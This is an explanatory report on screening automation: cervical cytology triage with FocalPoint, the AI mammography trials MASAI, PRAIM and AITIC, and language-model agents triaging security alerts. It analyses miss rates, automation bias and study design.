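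Eight of the 10 cases came from non-routine samples, such as those from women with a previous abnormal result. The table covers only routine samples. Its last two columns show, for each group, what would have happened if the laboratory had filed that group and all the groups ranked below it.

| FocalPoint's ranking | Slides | CIN2+ cases | Share of slides unread | Share of cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
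| No further review | 3,740 | 2 | 22% | 0.9% |
| Group 5 (lowest of the rest) | 2,910 | 9 | 39% | 5% |
| Group 4 | 2,745 | 12 | 55% | 10% |
| Group 3 | 2,717 | 20 | 70% | 19% |
| Group 2 | 2,708 | 27 | 86% | 32% |
| Group 1 (highest) | 2,411 | 152 | 100% | 100% |

Filing the same number of routine slides at random would have lost about 48 cases instead of 2. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few cases, and the true loss could be as high as about 3%. The result also depends on the cutoff the laboratory chooses. Filing group 5 as well would have raised the number of lost cases from 2 to 11.

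Among non-routine samples, the category contained 8 of 99 cases (about 8%). The FDA's exclusion of high-risk slides therefore made a large difference. A laboratory that ignored this exclusion would have missed one case for every 457 slides it left unread, compared with one in 1,870 for routine samples.

These counts leave out disease that the manual reader also missed, because those women were not normally sent for colposcopy. This omission matters for judging the whole screening programme, but less for deciding whether to stop reading these slides, because manual reading would not have caught those cases either.

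Following women to their next screening can reveal some of the disease that both readings missed. Kitchener and colleagues cite Troni and colleagues' Italian study of 30,658 women who returned after a negative result. The rate of CIN2+ did not differ significantly between women whose earlier smears had gone through AutoPap and those whose smears had the usual human reading. The study used conventional smears, but it supports the Manchester result.

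Rapid review would have been a poor safeguard for the unread slides. It would have missed all four cases of CIN3 or worse, which were found only because the laboratory also read the slides in full. An auditor who checked each filed slide quickly could easily have concluded that the category contained no serious disease.

### Why the two uses came out differently

To file a slide, FocalPoint only has to place it among the least suspicious. If the classification is uncertain, it can rank the slide higher and leave the decision to a person. Guided reading affects all the other slides, including nearly all those from women with disease, so even a modest rise in the readers' miss rate means many more missed cases.

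In the routine FocalPoint samples from women aged 25 to 64, manual reading found 31 cases of CIN2+ that the automated process missed. The "no further review" category can account for only about two of them. Using the machine to select which slides a person read was therefore its safer use in Manchester, since readers did worse when it also selected which parts of a slide they saw. Some mammography trials use AI in a similar way, to determine how many radiologists read each scan.

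Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing assisted reading. But they considered the "no further review" category reliable enough to study further as a way to save staff time, and proposed a three-year follow-up of women whose slides both the machine and the manual reader had passed.

The financial case was less clear. Reading the filed slides cost about £2,500 for each additional case of CIN2+, close to the average cost of finding a case by manual reading, so it was no worse value than the rest of the programme. But this figure includes the non-routine samples, where most of the missed cases were. For routine samples alone, it would be about four times as high if the saving per slide were the same. The researchers had not calculated this and recommended it as future work.

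### How HPV testing overtook the question

Almost all cervical cancers follow infection with a high-risk type of HPV, and a laboratory can test for the virus in the same liquid sample. In Manchester, the researchers expected only about 15% of women with normal smears to test positive. If every woman had the HPV test first, the laboratory could skip reading about 85% of the normal slides, far more than FocalPoint could file. The HPV test is also more sensitive than reading slides, and women who test negative may be able to wait longer before their next screening.

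Laboratories in the United States can now use HPV testing for primary screening. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for one test, the Aptima HPV Assay, lists this among its approved uses. A woman who tests negative may then have no slide to read, so laboratories have much less need for a machine that sorts normal slides.

A ranking machine could still help with the slides of women who test positive, but the figure of 2 cases in 222 would not apply to them, because disease is much more common in this group. It was also much more common in the non-routine samples, where the category performed worse. Kitchener and colleagues listed this as a question for further research.

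Newer software has revived the idea of leaving normal slides unread. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* covers 0.7 million women and reports that cytologists agreed with more than 99% of the software's normal results. In a laboratory like Manchester's, they would agree with about 90% even if the software called every slide normal. More encouragingly, the study found that assisted reading detected more CIN2+ than manual reading, but that result is for the software and cytologist together. To judge whether cytologists could stop reading the normal slides, a laboratory would need to know how many of those slides came from women with CIN2+, which MAVARIC measured for FocalPoint.

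## Breast screening: trials in which AI decides how many radiologists read

Nobody had to read a cervical smear that FocalPoint had filed. Breast screening allows a smaller reduction in human review, because most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), so software can remove one reader and still leave another. Researchers tested this arrangement in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women and published the main result in January 2026. They could also count missed cancers in a way the MAVARIC researchers could not, because many breast cancers that screening misses produce symptoms within a couple of years.

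### Double reading, recall and interval cancers

In double reading, two radiologists examine each mammogram. If either sees something suspicious, the programme usually holds a consensus meeting, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains for Norway. Radiologists there decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy.

The second reader finds a modest number of additional cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Swedish screening finds about 5 per 1,000, so the second reader would account for roughly one in eleven. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and double reading takes a lot of their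 time for each additional cancer found.

A woman whose mammogram looks normal does not have a biopsy, so the screening record cannot show whether the radiologists missed a cancer. Doctors diagnose some cancers after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, often because the woman has noticed a lump. These are called interval cancers. Cancer registries record them, and researchers can match them to earlier mammograms, which provides some of the missing outcomes for mammograms that were read as normal.

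Whether a study counts interval cancers greatly affects its results. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviews six studies that measured the accuracy of AI readers. Two counted only the cancers that screening had found, and four also counted interval cancers from the following 12 or 24 months. Counting only the cancers found by screening introduces verification bias and would make double reading appear to miss nothing. With interval cancers included, the German programme's two readers caught about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

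Some tumours grow after the mammogram, so an interval cancer is not always a miss. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues studied the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer. Two radiologists classed each woman's mammogram as a true negative, as showing minimal signs, or as a false negative. According to Lång and Josefsson's team, reviews of this kind find highly suspicious signs in about 20% to 30% of cases.

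Counting interval cancers also leaves out some misses. A slow-growing tumour that radiologists overlook may cause no symptoms before the next screening, and if they find it then, it counts as a success.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place at four screening sites in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women entered the trial and 172 declined. After a radiographer took each woman's images, a computer randomly assigned them to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The women and the radiographers did not know the assignment, but the radiologists did. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

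The software, Transpara version 1.7, gave each examination in the AI group a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. The score determined what happened next:

- **1 to 9:** One radiologist read the images.
- **10:** Two radiologists read them. For the top 1% of all examinations, the instructions were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
- **No score:** Two radiologists read the images without AI. The software failed to score 0.7% of examinations, so a failure led to more human review.

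Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were supposed to read the images before turning on the marks.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives their numbers as 82 and 93.

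| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. Interval cancers count as misses in the sensitivity figures, so the AI group's sensitivity is 338/(338 + 82), or 80.5%.

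A radiologist still read every examination. The 61,248 readings consist of one for each woman, a second for the 3,800 women with a score of 10, and a few thousand more, mostly for consensus meetings. MASAI therefore supports replacing the second reader for about nine examinations in ten, provided the first reader has the software's help. It did not test screening in which no radiologist reads the images.

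### What the non-inferiority margin rules out

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, considering how much reading the software might save. The new method would pass only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of its interval cancer rate to the old method's was below 1.20.

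The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial passed narrowly. At the control group's rate, that range corresponds to between about 62 fewer and about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

Passing such a test is much stronger evidence than failing to find a significant difference. A trial one-tenth the size with the same rates would also have found no significant difference, but its confidence interval would have run from about 0.34 to 2.3, so it could not have ruled out a doubling of interval cancers.

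MASAI narrowly showed non-inferiority, and only because the AI group happened to have fewer interval cancers than the control group. If each group had had 88, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.34, which is too high to show non-inferiority.

The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial therefore does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although Lund University headed its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only.

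The 20% margin limits the harm to the screened population, but it would also allow a large decline in the quality of the reading. If 20% to 30% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, the control group had about 19 to 28 visible misses. The other interval cancers would probably have occurred whoever read the images. A 20% rise in the total would be about 19 extra cancers, so visible misses would have risen by roughly 65% to 100%.

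### Evidence from Denmark and Germany

The Capital Region of Denmark also used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared women aged 50 to 69 screened before the region introduced the system with those screened after. According to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, one senior radiologist read the examinations that the software rated likely to be normal, about 70% of the total.

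In the Danish study, the reading workload fell by 33.5%, and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women. The share of women with a false positive fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, whereas in MASAI it hardly differed between the groups, possibly because Swedish radiologists already recalled few women. But the Danish study compared two periods, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes, such as different staff or equipment.

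*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reported on PRAIM, a much larger German study that covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. The research team included staff from Vara, which makes the software. Two radiologists read every examination in both groups, so PRAIM did not reduce the number of readers.

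Vara's software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, the software showed a warning that marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists accepted the warning 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and an examination counted in the AI group if at least one of them did. Some used the AI viewer for examinations tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom feature they wanted. The AI group therefore had more of the easy, healthy cases.

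The researchers had not expected this and changed their analysis to give most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. After this adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. The unadjusted increase was about 8%. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, and several alternative methods gave similar results, but the size of the benefit depends on the statistical model, unlike MASAI's result.

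### Leaving low-risk images unread

In MASAI's first analysis, of about 80,000 women, Lång and Josefsson's team broke down the AI group's cancers by score, and the results show why researchers want to go further.

| Score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

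If nobody had read the examinations that scored 1 to 7, three-quarters of the women would have had no human reader, and the programme would have missed 6 of the 244 cancers it detected (2.5%). With so few cases, the true share could be about 5%. At the researchers' assumed speed of 50 examinations an hour, radiologists spent about 100 hours reading for each of these six cancers.

The six cancers are only those found by a single reader who knew that the software had scored the images as low-risk. A second reader, or one who had not seen the score, might have found more. Two earlier retrospective studies of the same software version, one by Lauritzen's group, found that 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10 at the previous screening. The other 55% had lower scores, although many of those tumours were probably invisible at the time.

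The control group could provide a fairer count. Two radiologists independently read those images without AI, and the software has not scored them. Lång told AuntMinnie that scoring them is one of the next steps (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*). This would show how many cancers the two readers found among images scored 1 to 7.

#### Simulations on past images

*Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019) tested an earlier form of this idea on 2,652 past examinations, a quarter of which showed cancer. If radiologists had skipped the examinations that the AI scored 5 or below, reading would have fallen by 47% and 7% of the cancers would have been missed. Skipping only those scored 1 or 2 would have cut reading by 17% and missed 1% of the cancers.

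Filing examinations that scored 5 or below would therefore have lost a larger share of the cancers than the 2.5% in MASAI, and would have left fewer examinations unread. The images came from studies of radiologists' performance, not from a normal screening population, so the percentages may not apply to a real programme.

PRAIM took place in working clinics, but its evidence on unread images also comes from a simulation. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every examination tagged as normal had gone unread. Screening would have missed 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers, or 1.2%, and the group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's. Recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group.

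The 20 cancers are those that radiologists found despite the tag. The study did not yet include interval cancers, so it could not count cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed.

Past images are quite good for finding out which known cancers software would filter out, because its score does not depend on who reads the image later. They are less useful for predicting how radiologists would read the remaining images. In MASAI, removing the examinations that scored 1 to 7 would have made cancer four times as common among those left to read, which could change how radiologists judge each image. And when the software alone flags a past image, the woman usually had no further tests, so nobody knows whether the flag was correct.

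#### Prospective tests

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, has tested the unread category on new patients. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. They compared standard double reading with an AI-based strategy in the same 31,301 women. Under the AI-based strategy, examinations that Transpara classified as low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The plan was for radiologists to read examinations that scored above 7, according to CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*.

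Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy needed 63.6% less reading and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, about 7 more women per 1,000. With tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to build a layered image, detection and recall did not change significantly.

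*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, which sells Transpara, states that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and double reading missed 54. The detection rates imply a difference of about 31 cancers, not 43, so the two sets of figures may not count the same cases. If double reading found all 11, the AI strategy missed about 1 in 18 of the cancers that double reading found. Ten of the 11 had been caught by only one of the two radiologists, which suggests that they were hard to see.

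The trial combined two changes, as the original AutoPap study did: it left low-risk images unread, which can only lose cancers, and added AI support on the other images, which can find more. The higher total shows that the gain outweighed the loss. But a programme could keep AI support and have one person read the low-risk images, as in MASAI. To judge whether to drop that reader, it would need the number of cancers among the unread images alone. Some of the 11 may instead have had higher scores and been dismissed by radiologists.

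Every woman in AITIC also had standard double reading, so no one's care depended on the software alone. This design was ethical, and it let the researchers see what double reading would have added. They would need data on interval cancers to count the tumours that both strategies missed.

ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study of 55,581 women, used a similar paired design in which two radiologists again read every image. Software and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The software alone was comparable to double reading, according to AuntMinnie's 2023 report.

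Much of the other new prospective work adds AI to the existing readers. In the British GEMINI study, two people read every mammogram without seeing the software's output. If they cleared an examination that the software had flagged for recall, senior radiologists reviewed it, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026). This can catch cancers that the first readers missed, but people still read every image in the live procedure.

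### How AI advice affects the remaining reader

A single reader is a useful safeguard only if they sometimes disagree with the software, because a reader who always agreed would catch none of the cancers it missed. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, makes such disagreement less likely.

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, although the most experienced were affected least. The experiment took place outside normal screening and included far more errors than a good system should make, so it does not show how often this happens in a clinic.

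Automation bias can lead a radiologist to recall a woman unnecessarily after a false alarm, or to miss a visible cancer after a low score. Because the false-positive rate did not rise in MASAI, Lång and Josefsson's team concluded that AI had not introduced harmful automation bias. Radiologists were willing to overrule alarms, recalling only 39% of the women in the software's top 1% despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false positives.

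But an unchanged false-positive rate does not show whether screening missed visible cancers in low-scoring images. The interval cancer results are somewhat reassuring, but they cover the AI group as a whole, so extra cancers found among high-scoring images could have offset extra misses among low-scoring ones.

PRAIM provides weak evidence that such misses occur. Among examinations tagged as normal, radiologists found one cancer in about 7,700 in the AI group (20 of 154,891) and one in about 4,300 in the control group (25 of 107,164). Readers who used the AI viewer may have trusted the tag and looked less carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those without a tag or a safety-net warning. However, the groups were not randomly assigned, and the difference in detection is close to what chance could produce.

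The MASAI researchers deliberately used this bias. They expected radiologists to be less likely to recall healthy women if they knew an image was low-risk, and more alert if the score was high. This is probably a good trade-off for most women, but it makes a missed diagnosis more likely for the few who have cancer and a low score, because only one radiologist reads their images and expects to find nothing. Only about 1 in 1,000 of MASAI's single-read examinations led to a cancer diagnosis, so the low-prevalence effect seen in baggage screening would also make these cancers easier to miss.

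Delaying the AI's advice until radiologists have looked for themselves may help. PRAIM's safety net appeared only after a radiologist had judged the examination, and MASAI's marks were supposed to stay off until the end of the first look. Neither measure hides a low score or a "normal" tag. A programme could hide the score for a random sample of low-risk examinations and compare the results with those where it was shown. It could also add past mammograms with known cancers and low scores to the single reader's list, as airport testers add pictures of weapons to X-ray images.

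### Objections and the trialists' replies

#### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. She may then have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy, so more detection is not always better. Detecting harmless cancers also raises sensitivity, so higher sensitivity alone does not show that the extra detection benefits women.

The concern is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. MASAI found 68 in the AI group and 45 in the control group. PRAIM found 1.4 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 0.8 per 1,000 screened without it.

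Hernström and colleagues reply that low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, did not increase, with three in each group. About half of the extra in situ cases were high-grade, which often become invasive, and the researchers accept that the intermediate-grade ones could add to overdiagnosis. Most of the additional cancers in MASAI were small invasive tumours. But the largest increase by grade was in grade 1, the least aggressive (100 against 67), so overdiagnosis is a question for invasive cancers too.

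The AI group had 420 cancers and the control group 355, counting those found at screening and in the interval that followed. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so apart from chance, the additional 65 are cancers that AI-supported reading found early or that would otherwise never have come to light. If they were found early, the control group should catch up at later screenings, but overdiagnosis is the likelier explanation if the gap remains.

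The one favourable early sign is that the AI group had fewer cancers larger than 20 millimetres, 82 compared with 96 in the control group, counting both kinds of diagnosis. Earlier detection would produce such a difference, but a difference this small could also be due to chance.

Lauritzen also told RSNA that researchers need long-term results to ensure that overdiagnosis does not increase. Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up for their own answer.

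#### Other populations and equipment

MASAI used one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and one AI system. Most of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two could read alone. Lång and Josefsson's team list these limits, and Hernström and colleagues add that Swedish programmes recall few women. The researchers did not record ethnicity.

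PRAIM partly answers the objection, since it covered 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. But its radiologists always worked in pairs, so it does not show that a less experienced radiologist can safely read alone.

Scores can also shift between places. Transpara's makers calibrated it to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but in MASAI only 7.2% received that score. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a more serious case in Britain's National Health Service. Google's system did well on 115,973 past mammograms, but when researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the scores had shifted so much that they had to recalibrate the threshold. A programme that used the old threshold to assign readers could have assigned a single reader to too many women or too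 few.

The trial's average may also hide weaker performance on some cancers. Screening detected 31 invasive lobular cancers in the AI group and 40 in the control group, although detection of most other types was higher with AI. Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram and are more likely to become interval cancers. The difference may well be due to chance, but a programme should track lobular cancers separately.

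American screening differs further because one radiologist usually reads each examination, women often attend every year, and tomosynthesis is common (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026, *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*). Removing a reader there would leave the examination without a radiologist's reading, which MASAI did not test.

#### New software versions

Suppliers update their software much faster than researchers can count interval cancers. The women in MASAI had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, and the main result appeared in 2026. During PRAIM's 20 months, Vara updated its product ten times and the AI models three times.

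*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 of Transpara, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. The update would therefore have sent more of the cancers found at screening to two readers, but about the same share of interval cancers.

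Lång and Josefsson's team plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions of the AI software on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. This is a good test for images that no radiologist reads, where only the score matters, but a less complete one for AI-supported reading, because a new version may also change how radiologists behave. The test also works only if suppliers have not tuned the software on these images.

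The researchers consider continuous monitoring essential, partly because performance can drift after installation. But counting interval cancers is a slow way to detect problems. A region that screens 50,000 women a year at MASAI's rate would expect about 78 interval cancers, and chance alone would commonly change this by about 9 in either direction. A 20% rise would add only 16, and the region would not have the full count for at least two years. It can detect some problems sooner by tracking the share of examinations with each score and by sending a random sample of low-risk examinations to a second reader.

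### What screening bodies and regulators accept

European guidelines recommend double reading, and Lång and colleagues designed MASAI around that standard. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), written by an expert panel, calls MASAI a milestone and concludes that the results confirm a role for AI-supported reading. The panel is a professional group and does not run a national programme.

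Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, and so have other parts of Europe. Lång described the barrier to starting as "rather low", because starting mainly involves connecting the software to existing computer systems. Monitoring the software afterwards requires more work.

Neither Transpara's FDA clearance nor its European certificate covers leaving images unread, according to a disclaimer in ScreenPoint Medical's own account of the Spanish trial. Under both, the software is an aid to a doctor who reads the images, and decisions about a patient should not be based on its analysis alone. Elías-Cabot and colleagues called for further work on the legal and safety questions before programmes exclude low-risk mammograms from human reading.

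## Security operations centres: language models that close alerts

In security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer networks, software already closes alerts before anyone sees them. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) report in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* that their system closed 61% of about 3.1 million alerts in six months at Sophos, which monitors other organisations' networks. Researchers are now testing language models for the same job because a model can search the logs around an alert before deciding whether to close it.

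### First-level triage and alert volumes

Centres usually divide their analysts into tiers. Tier 1 looks at each new alert and either closes it or escalates it to tier 2, which investigates further. Tier 2 can correct a wrong escalation, but if tier 1 closes an alert about a real attack, the centre's records will list the attack as harmless activity, and analysts might never look at it again.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, describe centres that often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. They cite one estimate that nearly 99% of alerts are false positives and others of 40% to 45%. The estimates may differ partly because they define "false positive" differently. The 99% figure originally comes from the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, in which most of the "false positives" were nuisance alerts.

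Sophos's own records are more informative. Over an earlier six-month period, its analysts handled the 1,202,868 alerts (about 6,600 a day) that remained after other software had removed duplicates and applied filtering rules. They judged 161,886 of these (13.5%) worth investigating.

The evidence on how many alerts nobody examines is weaker. Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which no analyst reaches a decision, but rely on industry reports for the claim that backlogs are growing. A firmer figure comes from one provider, where AACT closed about 1.9 million alerts in six months before they reached an analyst's queue. Without AACT, analysts might not have read each of those alerts carefully, since overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alert or skim them by severity.

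### Five agents on the same alerts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language-model agents do tier-1 triage. An agent here is a program in which the model chooses which searches to run and decides whether to close or escalate the alert. The paper's benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays recorded network logs through Wazuh, a system that stores logs, lets analysts search them and raises alerts. Each agent started with one alert and had to find any other evidence itself.

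The main test used 1,247 alerts from a four-day scenario. Of these, 225 came from an attack and 1,022 did not. All the agents used the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same search tools, but they organised the work in five ways:

- **Direct-Prompt:** The model makes up to three searches and decides in one pass.
- **ReAct:** The model makes up to five searches, using each result to choose the next.
- **Self-Consistency:** Three separate ReAct investigations vote on the decision.
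- **Self-Refine:** The model investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision.
- **Chain-of-Verification:** The model investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision.

The published rates imply these counts.

| Approach | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Share of all alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 10.8% |
| ReAct | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 9.9% |
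| Self-Consistency | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 8.5% |
| Self-Refine | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 14.0% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 10.9% |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attack alerts. It also used the least text, about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per alert, compared with 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification, which missed the most.

Most of the missed alerts were recognisable. At least one of the five agents escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, and all five missed the other 26 (11.6%). A centre that ran all five agents and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would have missed only those 26, but it would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts.

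### Why the agents closed real attacks

The researchers examined the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three patterns behind the misses.

The agents tended to close an alert when their searches found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. But an empty search shows only that the query had no matches, perhaps because it covered the wrong period or looked for the wrong name.

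Across the five approaches, 1,148 alerts were dismissed after investigations that found no records. Of these, 211 (18%) were attack alerts, almost exactly the same share as in the whole sample, so finding nothing was poor evidence that an alert was harmless. FirstEnergy's operators were falsely reassured in the same way by their silent alarms, but here the agent had chosen the search that found nothing.

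Empty searches are associated with misses but may not cause them, because some alerts may be both hard to look up and hard to judge. One comparison suggests that the searches themselves mattered. On the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found some records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because it found no records much more often.

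Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 errors and turning 79 correct decisions into errors. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. Self-Refine mostly began escalating harmless alerts, increasing the number escalated from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification mostly dismissed attacks it had already caught, reducing the number caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had found no new record, so it was reinterpreting evidence it had already seen.

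The agents also did no more work before closing an alert than before escalating one, although a wrong closure is harder to correct. Their average number of searches differed by at most 25% between the two decisions. Four of the five approaches had found fewer records when they closed an alert than when they escalated one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

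### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design a new system, AIDA, which gives the investigation, the challenge and the final decision to separate agents:

1. The Strategist requests up to five searches and commits to a verdict, citing the records that support it. A conventional program runs the searches and logs every result, including searches that failed or found nothing.
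2. The Adversary checks the verdict against the logged evidence, without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that something important is missing.
3. The Judge decides, or asks for another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds. To close an alert, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or a search thorough enough to justify closure.

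On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless ones. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, more than any of the original approaches, but attack alerts made up 18.0% of the sample, so a perfect system would have sent nearly as many. Each alert took about 13 seconds to process and cost about $0.11, or roughly $1,100 a day for a centre that receives 10,000 alerts a day.

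AIDA made an average of 4.79 searches before closing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one, correcting the imbalance seen in the other agents. It always retrieved at least one record before making a final decision on an attack alert.

The Challenger and the Judge do not seem to explain the fall in misses. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to cancel a false escalation, so it never caught an attack that the Strategist had wanted to dismiss. The researchers also removed parts of the system and tested it on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack, with these results.

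| Agents used | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed as few attacks as the full system and used less than a fifth as many tokens. The differences in misses are too small to rank the four versions, but most of the improvement over the original agents was present before any challenge to the verdict.

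The Strategist's instructions may account for much of the gain. They state that, for scanning and other reconnaissance, the alert itself is often the only sign of an attack, so a lack of supporting records does not show that the alert is harmless. They also favour escalation if the alert shows traces of an attacker's tool. Tsegai and colleagues do not report giving this advice to the five original approaches. They had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. Running Direct-Prompt with the same advice would show how much of the gain came from the wording rather than the design.

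### How far the result reaches

Nearly all the attack alerts in the main test came from the early stages of one attack. Of these, 126 came from the attacker guessing the addresses of hidden web pages and 94 from scanning the website software WordPress for weaknesses. Only five alerts came from other stages, three from scanning for network services and two from an attempt to gain administrator rights.

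AIDA missed four of those five. Direct-Prompt's published totals imply that it also caught only one, so all of AIDA's improvement came from the 220 reconnaissance alerts. Five cases are too few to estimate a miss rate, but they include the most serious alerts in the sample, because an intruder who is gaining administrator rights has already broken in.

The reconnaissance alerts were also easy to separate from the rest. Two detection rules for web-server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed all others would have missed 5 attack alerts and raised no false alarms, fewer than AIDA in both cases. Nobody could have known this in advance, and on another network the same errors might come mostly from broken links. But because such a simple filter would have worked on this sample, a low miss rate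 on it is weak evidence that a system can investigate subtler attacks.

The miss rates are also per alert, and one attack can raise many alerts. If an agent escalates 60 of 100 alerts from one scan, an analyst will probably notice the scan. Direct-Prompt's 40.4% miss rate therefore overstates how often it would miss this attacker entirely. But if an attack raises only one or two alerts, closing one may hide the whole attack.

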